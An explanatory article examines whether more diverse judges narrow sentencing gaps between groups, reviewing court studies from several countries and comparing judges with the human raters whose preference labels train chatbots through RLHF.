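# Does diversity among decision-makers reduce group disparities? Evidence from judges and from the raters who train AI systems

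## What do disparity, bias and diversity mean here, and how do raters train an AI system?

Many institutions leave decisions about people to a small number of judges, examiners or officials, most of whom often come from the same few social groups. One argument for making these decision-makers more diverse is that they would then treat people more equally. Courts are a good place to test this argument because they record every outcome and many assign cases at random. A 2005 study of US federal trial courts found that districts with more female judges had a smaller gap between men's and women's prison sentences for serious offences, and researchers have since revisited the question with better data.

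AI companies pay people, called raters or annotators, to compare a chatbot's answers and pick the better one, and they use those choices to train the chatbot. If the make-up of a court can change how it sentences, the make-up of a rater pool (all the raters whose choices go into one training set) might change how a chatbot answers.

### Disparity and bias

A disparity is a difference in average outcomes between two groups, whatever its cause. In fiscal year 2025, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Federally Sentenced Women*, women in the federal system received an average sentence of 33 months and men 53, a disparity of 20 months. Bias means treating otherwise similar cases differently because of group membership. It might account for much of this gap or none of it, because the women's and men's cases also differed in other ways. About 71% of the women had little or no criminal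 record, compared with 47% of the men, and 9% of the women's cases involved weapons, compared with 13% of the men's.

A hypothetical example shows how much disparity and bias can differ. A hundred women and a hundred men have committed the same offence. Seventy of the women and fifty of the men are first offenders, and the rest have a criminal record. The table gives the sentences, in months, that three judges would impose.

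| Judge | Woman, first offence | Woman with a record | Man, first offence | Man with a record | Women's average | Men's average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 20 | 60 | 20 | 60 | 32 | 40 | 8 |
| Harsh on women | 28 | 68 | 20 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Lenient to women | 10 | 50 | 20 | 60 | 22 | 40 | 18 |

The even-handed judge looks only at the record. Women's sentences are still eight months shorter on average because more of them are first offenders, so there is a disparity but no bias. The harsh judge gives every woman eight months more than a man with the same record, which makes the averages equal, so comparing only the averages would not reveal the bias.

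In real cases many facts may be relevant, and people disagree about which ones should count. Gertner (2020), in *Women and Sentencing*, points out that family ties play a larger part in women's offences and in their chances of rehabilitation, that imprisoning women has a disproportionate effect on the children in their care, and that women who offend alongside men are less often the leaders and have sometimes acted under coercion. A judge who weighs these facts may give women shorter terms without treating sex itself as a reason. We cannot tell from statistics whether family duty is a proper ground for a shorter sentence. The National Academies' *Determinants of Sentences* describes a similar disagreement over employment. Having a job suggests a lower risk of reoffending, which is a reason to count it, but it is also closely linked with race, which is a reason not to. Maryland dropped it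 from its sentencing guidelines in the early 1980s.

Sources also define disparity differently. The encyclopedia entry *Sentencing* treats it as a difference that need not come from prejudice. The National Academies use the word only when similar cases end in different sentences. Under that definition, a court where every judge added the same penalty for race would have discrimination but no disparity.

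Researchers usually look for bias by comparing groups after adjusting for the relevant facts, but they can adjust for too little or too much. If a study of bank loans leaves out the applicants' savings, a difference in circumstances can look like bias. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) describes this as the familiar weakness of such comparisons. If the study adjusts for too much, it hides real bias. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) gives the example of redlining, where a lender turns down whole neighbourhoods as a way of turning down minority borrowers. Adjusting for neighbourhood makes that lender appear unbiased.

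The redlining problem also arises in federal sentencing. Most earlier studies of the sex gap adjusted for the severity of the offence at sentencing, after prosecutors and judges had already shaped it through charging, plea bargaining and fact-finding. *Estimating Gender Disparities in Federal Criminal Cases* (Starr, 2012) adjusted instead for the offence at arrest and criminal history, and found an average gap of over 60% in favour of women, much larger than earlier estimates.

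### What "more diversity reduces disparity" can mean

The composition of a court or rater pool is the share of its members who belong to each social group. "Diversity" is a looser term than "composition". In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) calls a rater pool diverse if it contains a wide range of relevant differences, and representative if its membership roughly matches the population's. The federal bench has been neither very diverse nor representative by sex. Of the 1,398 federal judges in Cohen and Yang's *Judicial Politics and Sentencing Decisions* (2019), who sentenced defendants between 1999 and 2015, 79.6% were men.

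The claim that more diversity reduces disparity can mean that the gap between groups shrinks, that decisions become less biased, or that the under-represented group ends up better off. These outcomes often occur together. If a group has few members on the bench and gets longer sentences because of bias, removing the bias achieves all three, and most people probably have this case in mind. Sentencing by sex doesn't fit this case, because women are a minority of federal judges but receive shorter sentences than men.

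In the invented court, replacing the lenient judge with the even-handed one cuts the gap from 18 months to 8 and makes the decisions fairer, but the average woman serves ten months more. Replacing the even-handed judge with the harsh one then eliminates the gap, but it makes the decisions less fair, and women again serve longer. A gap can therefore shrink whether decisions become fairer or less fair. It could also shrink without any woman serving longer, if judges shortened men's sentences.

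Even in a careful study, the size of a gap does not show which group was treated differently. Cohen and Yang found that the gap between men's and women's sentences was 2.0 months wider under Republican-appointed judges than under Democratic-appointed ones. That is 17% of the baseline gap, which implies a baseline of about a year. Because their statistical model allows each judge a different overall level of severity, it estimates how the gaps differ but not whether women fared better under the Republican appointees or men fared worse.

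Critics of equal treatment as a goal have complained, about both courts and software, that it can leave a group worse off. Raeder (1993), in *Gender Issues in the Federal Sentencing Guidelines and Mandatory Minimum Sentences*, argued that the supposedly gender-neutral federal guidelines, which came into force in 1987, had backfired against women because their drafters had violent men and major drug dealers in mind. In machine learning the term is "levelling down", which *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) applies to methods that equalise a model's performance across groups partly by making it worse for the group it worked better for, with no direct benefit to anyone else. Lengthening women's sentences without changing men's would close the sentencing gap in the same way. Whether that counts as levelling down or as the end of undeserved leniency depends on how much of the gap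 was due to bias.

In-group bias means favouring people who share the decision-maker's own group. It does not explain well the 2005 finding that courts with more female judges had a narrower gap between men's and women's sentences. Women already receive shorter sentences than men, so female judges who favoured women would widen the gap.

### Comparing courts and comparing judges

Comparing courts that have many female judges with courts that have few can't by itself show whether female judges sentence differently, because the courts differ in other ways too. One court may be in a big city, see different kinds of crime, or have prosecutors with different habits, and any of these could affect the sentences of every judge there. Comparing judges within one court removes most of these differences, since the judges share a region and a prosecutor's office. But some judges may still get different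 cases, because lawyers steer towards a judge they expect to be sympathetic or because judges pick cases that interest them.

Random assignment addresses that worry. The court allocates cases to judges by chance, so over many cases each judge receives much the same mix, and researchers can trace a difference in outcomes to the judge. Clerks used to draw a card with a judge's name from a shuffled deck for each new case, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee's *Random Assignment of Federal Judges Is Important to Retain Public Confidence* (2025). Software now makes the selection. Some districts have divisions with only one judge, so assignment within those divisions isn't random.

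Cohen and Yang checked whether cases had been assigned to judges at random in their data of more than half a million cases. Women made up 13.6% of the defendants before Republican appointees and 13.5% of those before Democratic appointees. Within a given court and year, a defendant's race, sex, age, education and other traits together did not predict the judge's appointing party or sex.

Comparing whole courts can give a different answer from comparing judges within the same court. An earlier paper compared whole courts and found that racial gaps in sentencing did not vary with the share of Democratic appointees. Cohen and Yang compared judges within courts and found that the sentencing gap between black defendants and similar defendants who were not black was 3.0 months larger under Republican appointees than under Democratic appointees. That difference is about 65% of the baseline racial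 gap.

Random assignment of cases does not solve every problem in comparing female and male judges. Judges themselves are not appointed at random. In Cohen and Yang's data, women made up 26.5% of Democratic appointees and 15.7% of Republican ones, so a difference between female and male judges might partly be a difference between parties. Cases are also assigned after prosecutors have filed the first charges, and Starr traces most of the sex gap to decisions before sentencing. Finally, a comparison within one court is poor at detecting influence between colleagues. If a female judge's arrival changes how the men around her sentence, sentencing shifts across the whole court, and only a comparison with other courts, or with the same court at an earlier date, could detect the change.

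### From two answers to a trained model

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, first learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text. At that stage it reproduces the patterns in that text, including harmful and biased ones. Developers then usually train it on examples of good answers before bringing in raters.

Suppose a 45-year-old user asks whether it is too late to retrain as a nurse. The model produces two answers. One briskly lists the entry requirements, while the other opens with encouragement and dwells on the physical strain of the job. A rater reads both and picks the first. The record of that choice is called a preference label. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), the datasets open to researchers include the question, the two answers and the choice, often with a time and less reliably with a code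 for the rater. The paper stresses that a label records a rater's comparison in particular circumstances and does not measure quality directly.

When several raters judge the same pair of answers, the developer needs an aggregation rule, such as majority vote or averaging, to combine their labels into one training signal. The labels then train a separate reward model to score answers, with higher scores for the kinds of answers raters tended to pick. The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the chatbot directly, raising the probability of the preferred answer in each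 pair relative to the rejected one.

The mix of raters affects training through the labels they give. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that fitting a single reward model to a mixed pool in effect averages the groups' preferences, weighting each group by its share of the feedback. If nine labels in ten come from people who like brisk answers, the reward model will score brisk answers higher.

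Companies still use such labels for their newest models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the jobs of its crowd workers, whom it engages through outside platforms. The passage on these workers covers their pay and working conditions but not who they are. Labels are only one part of the training. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) lists user feedback and text from other models in the training data of recent Claude models, and says the later training aims to make the model's behaviour fit a written constitution, the company's statement of the values it wants the model to have. Some developers use a language model instead of people to do the ranking.

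### Judges and raters

The comparison to test treats raters as the counterparts of judges, and the people whom a model's answers concern as the counterparts of defendants. Those people may be users who ask for advice, or job applicants whose CVs an employer gives to the model. The terms "disparity" and "bias" apply fairly easily to AI systems. There is a disparity if a chatbot suggests lower salary demands to women than to men on average, and bias if it does so because of their sex when their CVs are identical.

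Other parts of the comparison are weaker. A judge sees the defendant and sets the sentence, while a rater sees only two pieces of text and makes a choice that affects other people only after aggregation and training combine it with thousands of others.

It is also unclear whose judgement a rater is supposed to exercise. Coyne distinguishes raters who extend the designers' judgement to new cases, raters who provide evidence about some fact or about the community's views, and raters who have a say because they represent the public. OpenAI's researchers gave the raters for InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, the first of these roles. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they favoured applicants who agreed with them. To the extent that such screening works, changing who the raters are should make little difference. No court screens its judges for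 agreement in quite this way.

Raters are in one respect easier to study than judges, because a hundred raters can label the same pair of answers. A defendant normally gets one trial judge and one sentence, so researchers can only compare judges across different cases.

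## What did the original study of female judges find?

By the early 2000s, several studies of federal courts had found that women received shorter sentences than men with similar offences and criminal records. It was unclear whether judges favoured women or the women differed from the men in ways that weren't recorded in the data. Schanzenbach (2005), in *Racial and Sex Disparities in Prison Sentences*, examined whether the gap changed with the make-up of the bench. If it did, the judges were probably part of the cause, because a gap that came only from facts about the defendants should be much the same whoever the judges were.

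Schanzenbach compared federal districts, each of which has its own trial court, rather than individual judges. He estimated whether sentences, and the gaps between groups of defendants, varied with the sex, race and party of a district's judges.

The judges' sex and race had little influence on prison sentences in general. But for serious offences, the gap between men's and women's sentences was smaller in districts where more of the judges were women. He called this result "quite striking" in a longer version of his abstract, reproduced in the blog post *Do women receive lighter prison sentences than men?*

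The share of female judges could change the gap between men's and women's sentences without changing the overall average much, because women are a small minority of federal defendants (12% in fiscal year 2025, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission). If every woman's sentence rose by eight months and men's stayed the same, the average over all defendants would rise by only about one month. If men's sentences fell by eight months instead, the average would fall by about seven. Schanzenbach's two findings therefore fit longer sentences for women somewhat better than shorter sentences for men, although a small change in either would be hard to detect.

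### The paternalism interpretation

Schanzenbach read the result as evidence of "a paternalistic bias among male judges that favors female offenders". On this reading, male judges tend to see women as less to blame or more in need of protection, and female judges do so less. Adding women to the bench would then reduce the overall effect of this bias, which is the reverse of in-group bias because it favours the opposite sex.

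This interpretation takes the female judges' sentences as the neutral standard. If the female defendants had played smaller parts in the crimes, the male judges might have been right to give them shorter sentences, and the female judges might have been too harsh.

Starr tested some of these possibilities on federal cases from 2001 to 2009, though without separating male from female judges. She found that men's sentences were 66% longer than those of comparable women in cases with several defendants, and 51% longer in cases with one. The larger gap in cases with several defendants fits the theory that courts see women as followers of their male partners. She could not tell from her data whether that perception was accurate, and some lawyers told her that courts may simply assume it.

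Her results on children look more like selective sympathy. The gap was largest among single parents, at 67%, and smallest among people without children, at 52%. Officials may have been trying to keep mothers with their children, since female defendants more often have sole custody. But single fathers got longer sentences than otherwise similar single men without children, even though other research suggests that a father's imprisonment harms his children too. Starr concluded that childcare and roles in the offence each explained part of the gap, and that discrimination could plausibly explain some of the rest.

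Butcher, Park and Piehl (2017), in *Comparing Apples to Oranges*, found that judges also differ considerably in how they treat women and men, so the choice of judges could matter. But they found little evidence that a taste for discrimination explained this variation.

### Race and party

Schanzenbach's results on race were mixed, and he thought they could be interpreted in different ways. According to Ward, Farrell and Rousseau's *Does Racial Balance in Workforce Representation Yield Equal Justice?* (2009), he found that a larger share of minority judges had both advantages and disadvantages for minority defendants, mainly in certain kinds of case. One explanation he offered was that black judges may sympathise more with black victims and therefore punish black defendants more strictly.

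Ward and colleagues also write that racial and sex gaps shrank most clearly for less serious offences. In his own abstract, however, Schanzenbach reports the reduction in the sex gap for serious offences, and his account is safer to follow.

He found little evidence that the party make-up of a district's bench affected disparities, unlike Cohen and Yang in their later comparison within courts.

### How large was the gap?

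Estimates of the sex gap in sentencing depend heavily on which facts a study holds constant. Starr reports that Schanzenbach found an average gap of around 10%, while another study of federal data found about 30%. Starr herself estimated that men's sentences were 63%, or 23 months, longer than those of comparable women.

Much of the difference arises because she adjusted for the offence at arrest. Her estimate shrank by nearly two thirds when she instead used the final offence level, a score that the federal guidelines combine with criminal history to set a recommended sentencing range.

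She also found that the judge's final choice of sentence accounted for 37% of the gap that had opened since arrest in drug cases, and 27% in other cases. In the non-drug cases, 60% came from "sentencing fact-finding", which settles matters such as how much money a fraud involved or who led the scheme. Judges formally make these findings, but they usually adopt what the prosecution and defence have agreed. In one survey that Starr cites, 92% of judges said their findings infrequently or never departed from the plea agreement.

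Schanzenbach's result therefore concerns a fairly small part of the difference in how courts and prosecutors treat men and women. Even if female judges had removed the whole 10% gap he measured, most of the gap Starr measured would probably have remained. Schanzenbach also found his effect in serious cases, which is a little surprising because in Starr's data the judge's final choice mattered more for lighter sentences, especially in deciding whether someone went to prison at all, while fact-finding mattered more for long sentences.

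The gap has persisted. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Demographic Differences in Sentencing* (2023) estimated that women's sentences in fiscal years 2017 to 2021 were 29.2% shorter than men's after statistical adjustment. Expressed the same way, Starr's 63% means women's sentences were about 39% shorter. Among people who went to prison, women's terms were only 11.3% shorter, so much of the overall gap came from the decision whether to imprison. Women were 39.6% more likely to receive probation.

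The U.S. Sentencing Commission's newest figures, for fiscal year 2025, are not adjusted for differences between cases. They show that 81% of the women and 95% of the men went to prison. The bottom of the guideline range averaged 51 months for women and 65 for men, a gap of 14 months before judges chose the sentences. The gap in the sentences themselves was 20 months, because women's sentences averaged 18 months below their guideline minimum and men's averaged 12 months below theirs. Judges were not solely responsible for these reductions, since some of them rewarded defendants for helping the prosecution, and prosecutors have to request those.

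### Why a comparison of districts can mislead

Schanzenbach's reasoning works only if districts with many female judges are otherwise like districts with few. Ward and colleagues show how much districts varied in the early 2000s. Women held 20% of federal judgeships in 2001, but their share ranged from zero to 54% across districts. Felony cases per judge ranged from 25 to 364 a year. Weapons offences made up at most 12% of criminal filings in 14 districts and at least 30% in 12 others.

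An invented example shows the difficulty. Two districts have ten judges each, who hear equal numbers of similar serious cases. District A has two female judges and District B has six. Male defendants' sentences average 60 months in both districts. Female defendants' sentences average 44 months in A and 52 in B, so the gap is 16 months in A and 8 in B. The table gives three explanations for this difference, with the gap in months that each implies for male and female judges.

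| Explanation | A: male judges | A: female judges | A: average | B: male judges | B: female judges | B: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male judges are lenient to women | 20 | 0 | 16 | 20 | 0 | 8 |
| Prosecutors seek more leniency for women in A | 16 | 16 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Judges become less lenient to women as more women join the court | 16 | 16 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

A researcher who compares districts has only the two averages, which do not change from row to row. Replacing a male judge with a female one will narrow the gap if the first explanation is right, but will not change it if the second is. With records of each judge's sentences, the researcher could tell whether the first explanation is right but could not distinguish between the other two.

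The explanation involving prosecutors is plausible even for a study that adjusts for the offence level, because prosecutors decide when to ask for the reduction for cooperation and can do so after the offence level is settled. Starr found that women received this reduction in 20% of cases and comparable men in 17%.

Local politics may also matter. Kim, in a dissertation on federal sentences from fiscal years 2001 to 2010, found that leniency towards women was smaller in districts with more religious and politically conservative populations. Female judges are more common among Democratic appointees. If they are also more common in liberal districts, local politics would tend to widen the gap between men's and women's sentences where there are more female judges, which would have hidden part of the effect Schanzenbach found. Other differences between districts could just as easily have exaggerated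 it.

Researchers can adjust for the district traits they have measured, but not for all the local habits of a courthouse. The courts' small size is another problem. Ward and colleagues counted an average of seven judges per court, so one appointment changes the share of women by about 14 percentage points. A single judge's personal habits can then look like an effect of her sex.

### Later comparisons of whole districts

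Later studies mostly agree with Schanzenbach that the share of female judges has little effect on how severe sentences are overall. Schanzenbach and Tiller (2006) found no significant association between the share of female judges and the length of sentences, according to a table of earlier research in Boyd, Epstein and Martin's *Web Appendix to Untangling the Causal Effects of Sex on Judging*. Using data from 2015, Hartley and Tillyer (2019) found in *Inter-district variation and disparities in federal sentencing outcomes* that very little of the variation in sentences lay between districts, and that the demographic make-up of the bench did not predict it. Sentences were longer where defendants had worse criminal records and where judges more often stayed within the guideline range.

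In *Judicial diversity and sentencing disparity across US District Courts*, Crow and Goulette (2022) studied sentencing for drug and economic offences from 2007 to 2016. The share of judges who were women did not significantly predict the percentage of defendants who went to prison or the average sentence. The racial make-up of the judges did predict average sentences, but in opposite directions for the two kinds of offence, so a study that pooled them could have missed the effect.

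These results don't contradict Schanzenbach's main finding, because they concern the general level of sentences, while he found a change in the gap between men and women. As the arithmetic above shows, that gap could change a good deal while the average hardly moved. Crow and Goulette (2025), in *U.S. District Court Judicial Diversity*, came closer to his question by examining how changes in a court's make-up affected different groups of defendants. They concluded that a court's race and sex composition mattered "in both expected and unexpected ways". That supports the idea that composition can affect groups differently, but not that more diversity always means smaller gaps.

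Ward and colleagues asked the equivalent question about race. They used 55,892 cases of black or white defendants sentenced in 89 districts between October 2000 and September 2002. For each district, they divided the black share of judges by the black share of the local population, and did the same for prosecutors. A value of one means black people are as common in that job as in the local population.

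Black defendants had 14% higher odds of going to prison than white defendants in similar cases, though their prison terms were not significantly longer. The difference in imprisonment was smaller where black people were better represented among judges, and this pattern was much stronger for prosecutors. As the measure of black representation among prosecutors rose from zero to three, the predicted chance of prison for a black defendant fell from 96.6% to 93.2%. The chance for a white defendant rose, and at high levels of representation it was slightly higher than for a black defendant.

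This study has the same weakness as Schanzenbach's because it shows a pattern across districts, not what individual judges or prosecutors did. But it suggests another explanation for his result. He measured the makeup of the bench but not of the prosecutors' offices, where the share of women ranged from 27% to 73% across districts in Ward and colleagues' data. If districts with more female judges also had more female prosecutors, the prosecutors could have caused some of the effect he attributed to judges.

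## Does the finding survive when cases are assigned to judges at random?

Schanzenbach compared whole districts. Later researchers linked each case to the judge who decided it, in courts that assign cases at random or by rules that lawyers can't easily manipulate. In a study of half a million federal cases, the gap between women's and men's sentences was almost the same whether the judge was a woman or a man. Some studies of other courts also found no difference, while others found that judges favoured their own sex, the opposite of what Schanzenbach's interpretation implies.

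### Comparing the two gaps

Most of these studies rely on regression, a method that estimates how an outcome varies with several factors at once. The simplest version of the equation is:

sentence = a + b × (female defendant) + c × (female judge) + d × (female defendant and female judge)

Each bracket equals 1 if its description fits the case and 0 if it doesn't. In the invented example below, a is 60 months, b is −16, c is 0 and d is 8.

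| Judge | Men's sentences | Women's sentences | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | a = 60 | a + b = 44 | 16 |
| Female | a + c = 60 | a + b + c + d = 52 | 8 |

The interaction coefficient, d, is the difference between the two gaps. Women's sentences are 16 months shorter than men's before male judges, but only 8 months shorter before female judges. Under Schanzenbach's interpretation, d should be positive, as it is here, while in-group bias would make it negative. d alone does not show whether female judges were harsher to women or easier on men.

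Chance affects the estimate too, so researchers report a standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary between samples. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it, and values outside this interval fit the data poorly.

### Federal judges

Cohen and Yang matched federal sentencing records to judges' names for 546,916 cases. They compared defendants with the same type of offence and similar criminal records, and allowed for age, education and several other traits. Women's sentences were about 12 months shorter than men's.

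They mainly studied the party of the president who appointed each judge, but they also checked whether the judge's sex mattered. They estimated d at +0.384 months, or about 12 days, with a standard error of 0.493. The sign agrees with Schanzenbach, but the estimate is too close to zero to rule out chance. The 95% interval runs from −0.58 to +1.35 months. Since the gap is 11.9 months, female judges' gap could be anywhere from 5% wider to 11% narrower than male judges'.

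Even at the top of the interval, raising a court's share of female judges from 20% to 40% would narrow its average gap by only about eight days, unless the new judges also influenced their colleagues.

These figures apply to Democratic appointees, because the regression includes separate terms for Republican appointees. Adding the coefficients gives the following gaps, in months, for all four kinds of judge.

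| Judge | How much shorter women's sentences were than men's | How much longer black defendants' sentences were than others' |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic appointee, male | 11.9 | 5.0 |
| Democratic appointee, female | 11.5 | 3.5 |
| Republican appointee, male | 13.9 | 8.0 |
| Republican appointee, female | 13.5 | 5.5 |

Among both parties' appointees, the judge's sex made little difference to the gap between female and male defendants. Among Democratic appointees, however, the racial gap was 1.5 months (30%) narrower under female judges than under male judges, with an interval from 0.4 to 2.6 months. The racial gap under female Republican appointees was close to that under male Democratic appointees.

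The sample was large enough to detect fairly modest effects on the sex gap. The gap was 2.9 months narrower under Black judges than under other judges, and 1.8 months narrower under former prosecutors than under other judges. Both differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Cohen and Yang concluded that appointing more diverse judges could reduce disparities. Their estimates support this in some cases, such as the effect of female judges on the racial gap, but give little reason to expect that more female judges would narrow the sex gap.

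Female judges' sentences were only 0.3 months longer on average, which fits Schanzenbach's finding that judges' sex had little influence on sentences in general. But the two studies' findings differ on how both the judges' sex and their party are related to the sex gap, which makes it more likely that something else about the districts with many female judges explains his result.

Still, the federal evidence weakens his finding but does not refute it, because he found the narrower gap in serious cases. Cohen and Yang estimated that the sex gap was 21.2 months for serious offences, such as drug trafficking, firearms and violent crime, and 5.2 months for the rest, but they did not estimate how female and male judges differed within each group. Serious offences made up 59% of their cases. If female judges differed from male judges only in those cases, the top of the interval would mean that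 their gap was narrower by roughly two or three months out of 21. The effect in serious cases could be larger only if female judges had a wider gap than male judges in the less serious ones.

The size of the sex gap also depends on what the analysis adjusts for. Cohen and Yang left out the final offence level because judges can influence it. When they included it, as most earlier studies did, the sex gap fell from 11.8 months to 4.2. A narrowing of one month is well within the interval and would be nearly a quarter of that smaller gap. Their estimate for female judges comes only from the version without the offence level.

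Cohen and Yang could also match only about half of all federal cases to a judge, partly because sentences without prison time are hard to tell apart in the records. The matched cases had longer sentences, averaging 59.0 months compared with 46.8 months in the full data. Their estimate is therefore less informative about whether judges send someone to prison at all, a decision that accounts for much of the sex gap in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's figures.

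### Adult defendants in Texas and India

In *Do Judges' Characteristics Matter?*, Lim, Silveira and Snyder (2016) studied about 250,000 felony cases in Texas state courts. They found that having a judge of the same sex did not affect the length of a defendant's sentence. Theirs was one of the larger studies of the question.

However, their sample included only people who went to prison, which *Judicial Gender Match in Juvenile Courts* (Eren, Hjalmarsson and Ozturk, 2026) mentions as a possible source of error. If female judges spared some women prison altogether, the sample would miss that leniency. The women they still sent to prison would also have committed more serious crimes on average, so female judges might even look harsher toward women than they were.

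A much larger study, *In-Group Bias in the Indian Judiciary* (Ash, Asher and colleagues, 2023), collected more than five million criminal cases from 2010 to 2018. Indian courts assign cases to judges in a way that is close to random, though they don't use a lottery. Each police station's charges of a given kind go to a particular courtroom, judges rotate between courtrooms, and long delays make it hard to predict which judge will be sitting when a case comes up. The records did not give anyone's sex, so the researchers trained a computer model to infer it from names, and the model was right 97% of the time in a hand-checked sample.

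Male judges acquitted slightly fewer defendants than female judges, but the difference was almost the same for male and female defendants. The estimated advantage of having a judge of one's own sex was between 0.0 and 0.2 percentage points, depending on the adjustments, and the researchers could rule out an advantage of more than 0.6 points. Before any adjustment, 20.1% of women and 16.7% of men were acquitted, so even a 0.6-point effect would change that 3.4-point gap by less than a fifth. Ash and colleagues reached the same conclusion in the version they published in 2025.

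Only 27% of the outcomes in the Indian records were clearly good or bad for the defendant. The others included vague entries such as "disposed". When the researchers used only the clear outcomes, the estimate was still close to zero. In about half of the cases, the judge who made the final decision was not the one first assigned, which could have hidden an effect. But the estimates were the same for the cases that stayed with one judge.

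The Indian result doesn't show that the courts treat women and men fairly. Female and male judges might share the same bias, and in that case changing the mix of judges would not remove it.

### Juvenile courts in South Carolina

Eren and colleagues did find a difference, but in the opposite direction to Schanzenbach's. They studied 23,569 juvenile cases from 2002 to 2012, heard by 84 judges, about 30% of them women. Judges in South Carolina's family courts travel between counties, usually for about a week at a time, and the administration sets their schedules before anyone knows which cases they will hear.

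Judges incarcerated 10.0% of girls and 15.8% of boys. Eren and colleagues found that this gap was 2.6 percentage points wider among female judges than among male judges, a difference equal to 18% of the average incarceration rate of 14.2%. Combining these figures with the female judges' share of the cases, we estimate that the gap was very roughly 5 points among male judges and 8 points among female judges.

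It is less clear whether female judges were more lenient to girls than male judges were, harsher to boys, or both. In separate estimates for girls and boys, female judges were 1.4 percentage points less likely to incarcerate girls and 2.0 points more likely to incarcerate boys, but either difference could be due to chance.

The interval around the main estimate is wide, from 0.2 to 5.0 points. The researchers could usually identify the judge only when a single judge sat in a courthouse that day, which left them with 38% of the cases. When they added days on which several judges sat, all of the same sex, the number of cases rose to 36,729. The estimate was then 2.5 points, with an interval from 1.1 to 3.9, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

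They ran several other checks. When they linked each child to the judge who was sitting on the day the case first reached the juvenile system, instead of the judge who decided it, the effect disappeared, as expected if the deciding judge was responsible. When they shuffled the judges' sexes at random a thousand times, only 18 of the shuffles produced a larger effect in the same direction. They also compared the whole range of judges, not just the averages. Female judges tended to be stricter than male judges with boys and more lenient with girls, so a few unusual judges probably did not cause the result. This pattern was less certain for girls than for boys.

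When the judge was a woman rather than a man, enrolment in the last year of high school also shifted by 3.7 percentage points in favour of girls relative to boys. Only 17% of the young people in the study reached that year. Girls' schooling also improved relative to boys' among those who were never incarcerated, so the effect probably did not come only from keeping girls out of custody. As with incarceration, girls may have done better, boys worse, or both.

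In these courts, more female judges would probably have increased the disparity between girls and boys. The effect on bias would depend on which judges, if any, were treating girls and boys correctly. The state has no sentencing guidelines to compare the decisions with, and the researchers could not tell whether the female judges, the male judges or both were biased.

### Civil cases in Kenya and China

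Two studies of mostly civil disputes also found that judges favoured their own sex. *Do Judges Favor Their Own Ethnicity and Gender* (Chen, Siddiqi and colleagues, 2021) examined 29,571 cases from Kenya's higher courts, mainly civil claims and land disputes. Defendants were about 4 percentage points more likely to win if the judge shared their sex, and about 5 points more likely if the judge shared their ethnicity. Plaintiffs had no such advantage. The researchers suggest that judges feel a threat to their own group when one of its members is accused, but they could not test this.

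They also measured how far each judge's written decisions linked women with negative qualities or with family instead of career. Female defendants were about 2 percentage points less likely to win before a judge whose writing was one standard deviation more slanted against women. Judges therefore seem to differ in attitudes that matter for their decisions, and a judge's sex may be only a rough guide to those attitudes.

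*Do Judges Exhibit Gender Bias?* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies nearly all published divorce judgments in China, where lower courts have had to assign cases at random since 2014. Courts granted 26.5% of petitions overall. The grant rate for wives' petitions minus the rate for husbands' was 1.2 percentage points higher under female judges than under male judges. This difference came mainly from female judges' harsher treatment of husbands who filed for divorce. But the wife is the other party in these cases, so refusing a husband's petition often means siding with her.

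Chinese plaintiffs may withdraw a petition after they learn who the judge is, so the petitions that remain may no longer be a random mix. If husbands with weak cases withdrew more often when the judge was a woman, female judges would look kinder to husbands than they are, but other patterns of withdrawal could exaggerate the effect.

Either result is hard to apply to sentencing, because a judge in a civil case chooses between two parties, while a sentencing judge decides how severely the state should punish one person. The studies do show that judges can favour their own sex even when courts assign cases at random.

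### Why the results differ

Selective publication may explain part of the disagreement. Researchers may abandon studies that find no effect, or journals may reject them. Ash and colleagues looked for signs of this in nine earlier studies of in-group bias in courts, which covered ethnicity, race and religion as well as sex. To compare the studies, they divided each effect by the standard deviation of the outcome, which measures how much the outcome varies from case to case.

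The less precise studies tended to report larger effects, many of them just large enough to be statistically significant. If every study were published, the estimates from these studies would scatter on both sides of the true effect. Ash and colleagues estimated that a positive result that fell short of significance was about 3% as likely to be published as a significant one. After they corrected for this, the average effect fell from 0.24 standard deviations to 0.046.

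Nine studies are few for such a calculation, and the correction is uncertain. Researchers may also have chosen to study places where they had good reason to expect strong bias, such as Israeli courts with Jewish and Arab judges. But more than one researcher told Ash and colleagues about abandoning a project on in-group bias after early results showed no effect.

On the same scale, the South Carolina estimate is about 0.07 standard deviations and the Chinese one about 0.03. Both are much closer to the corrected average than to the original one, so the positive and null results differ less than they appear to. The federal estimate is less than 0.01, in the opposite direction. Selective publication probably had little effect on the federal estimate, because Cohen and Yang were writing about political parties and reported it only as a check.

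Schanzenbach's result may have been partly due to chance, because he tested many combinations of offences, group disparities and judges' traits. The more combinations a researcher tests, the more likely one of them will look striking by accident.

The studies also measured different decisions. In South Carolina the judge's sex affected whether a young person was incarcerated, while the Texas study measured sentence length for people already bound for prison. Eren and colleagues note that in other research, judges differed on one of these decisions but not the other. If judges' attitudes matter most in cases on the border between prison and probation, the Texas study would have missed most of the effect, and the federal study would have measured only part of it.

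Discretion, a judge's freedom to choose among outcomes, could matter for a similar reason. South Carolina's juvenile judges had no guidelines, and Chinese judges must decide whether a couple's relationship has "truly ruptured", which leaves a lot to their judgement. Federal judges have guidelines, which were binding until the Supreme Court made them advisory in *United States v. Booker* in January 2005.

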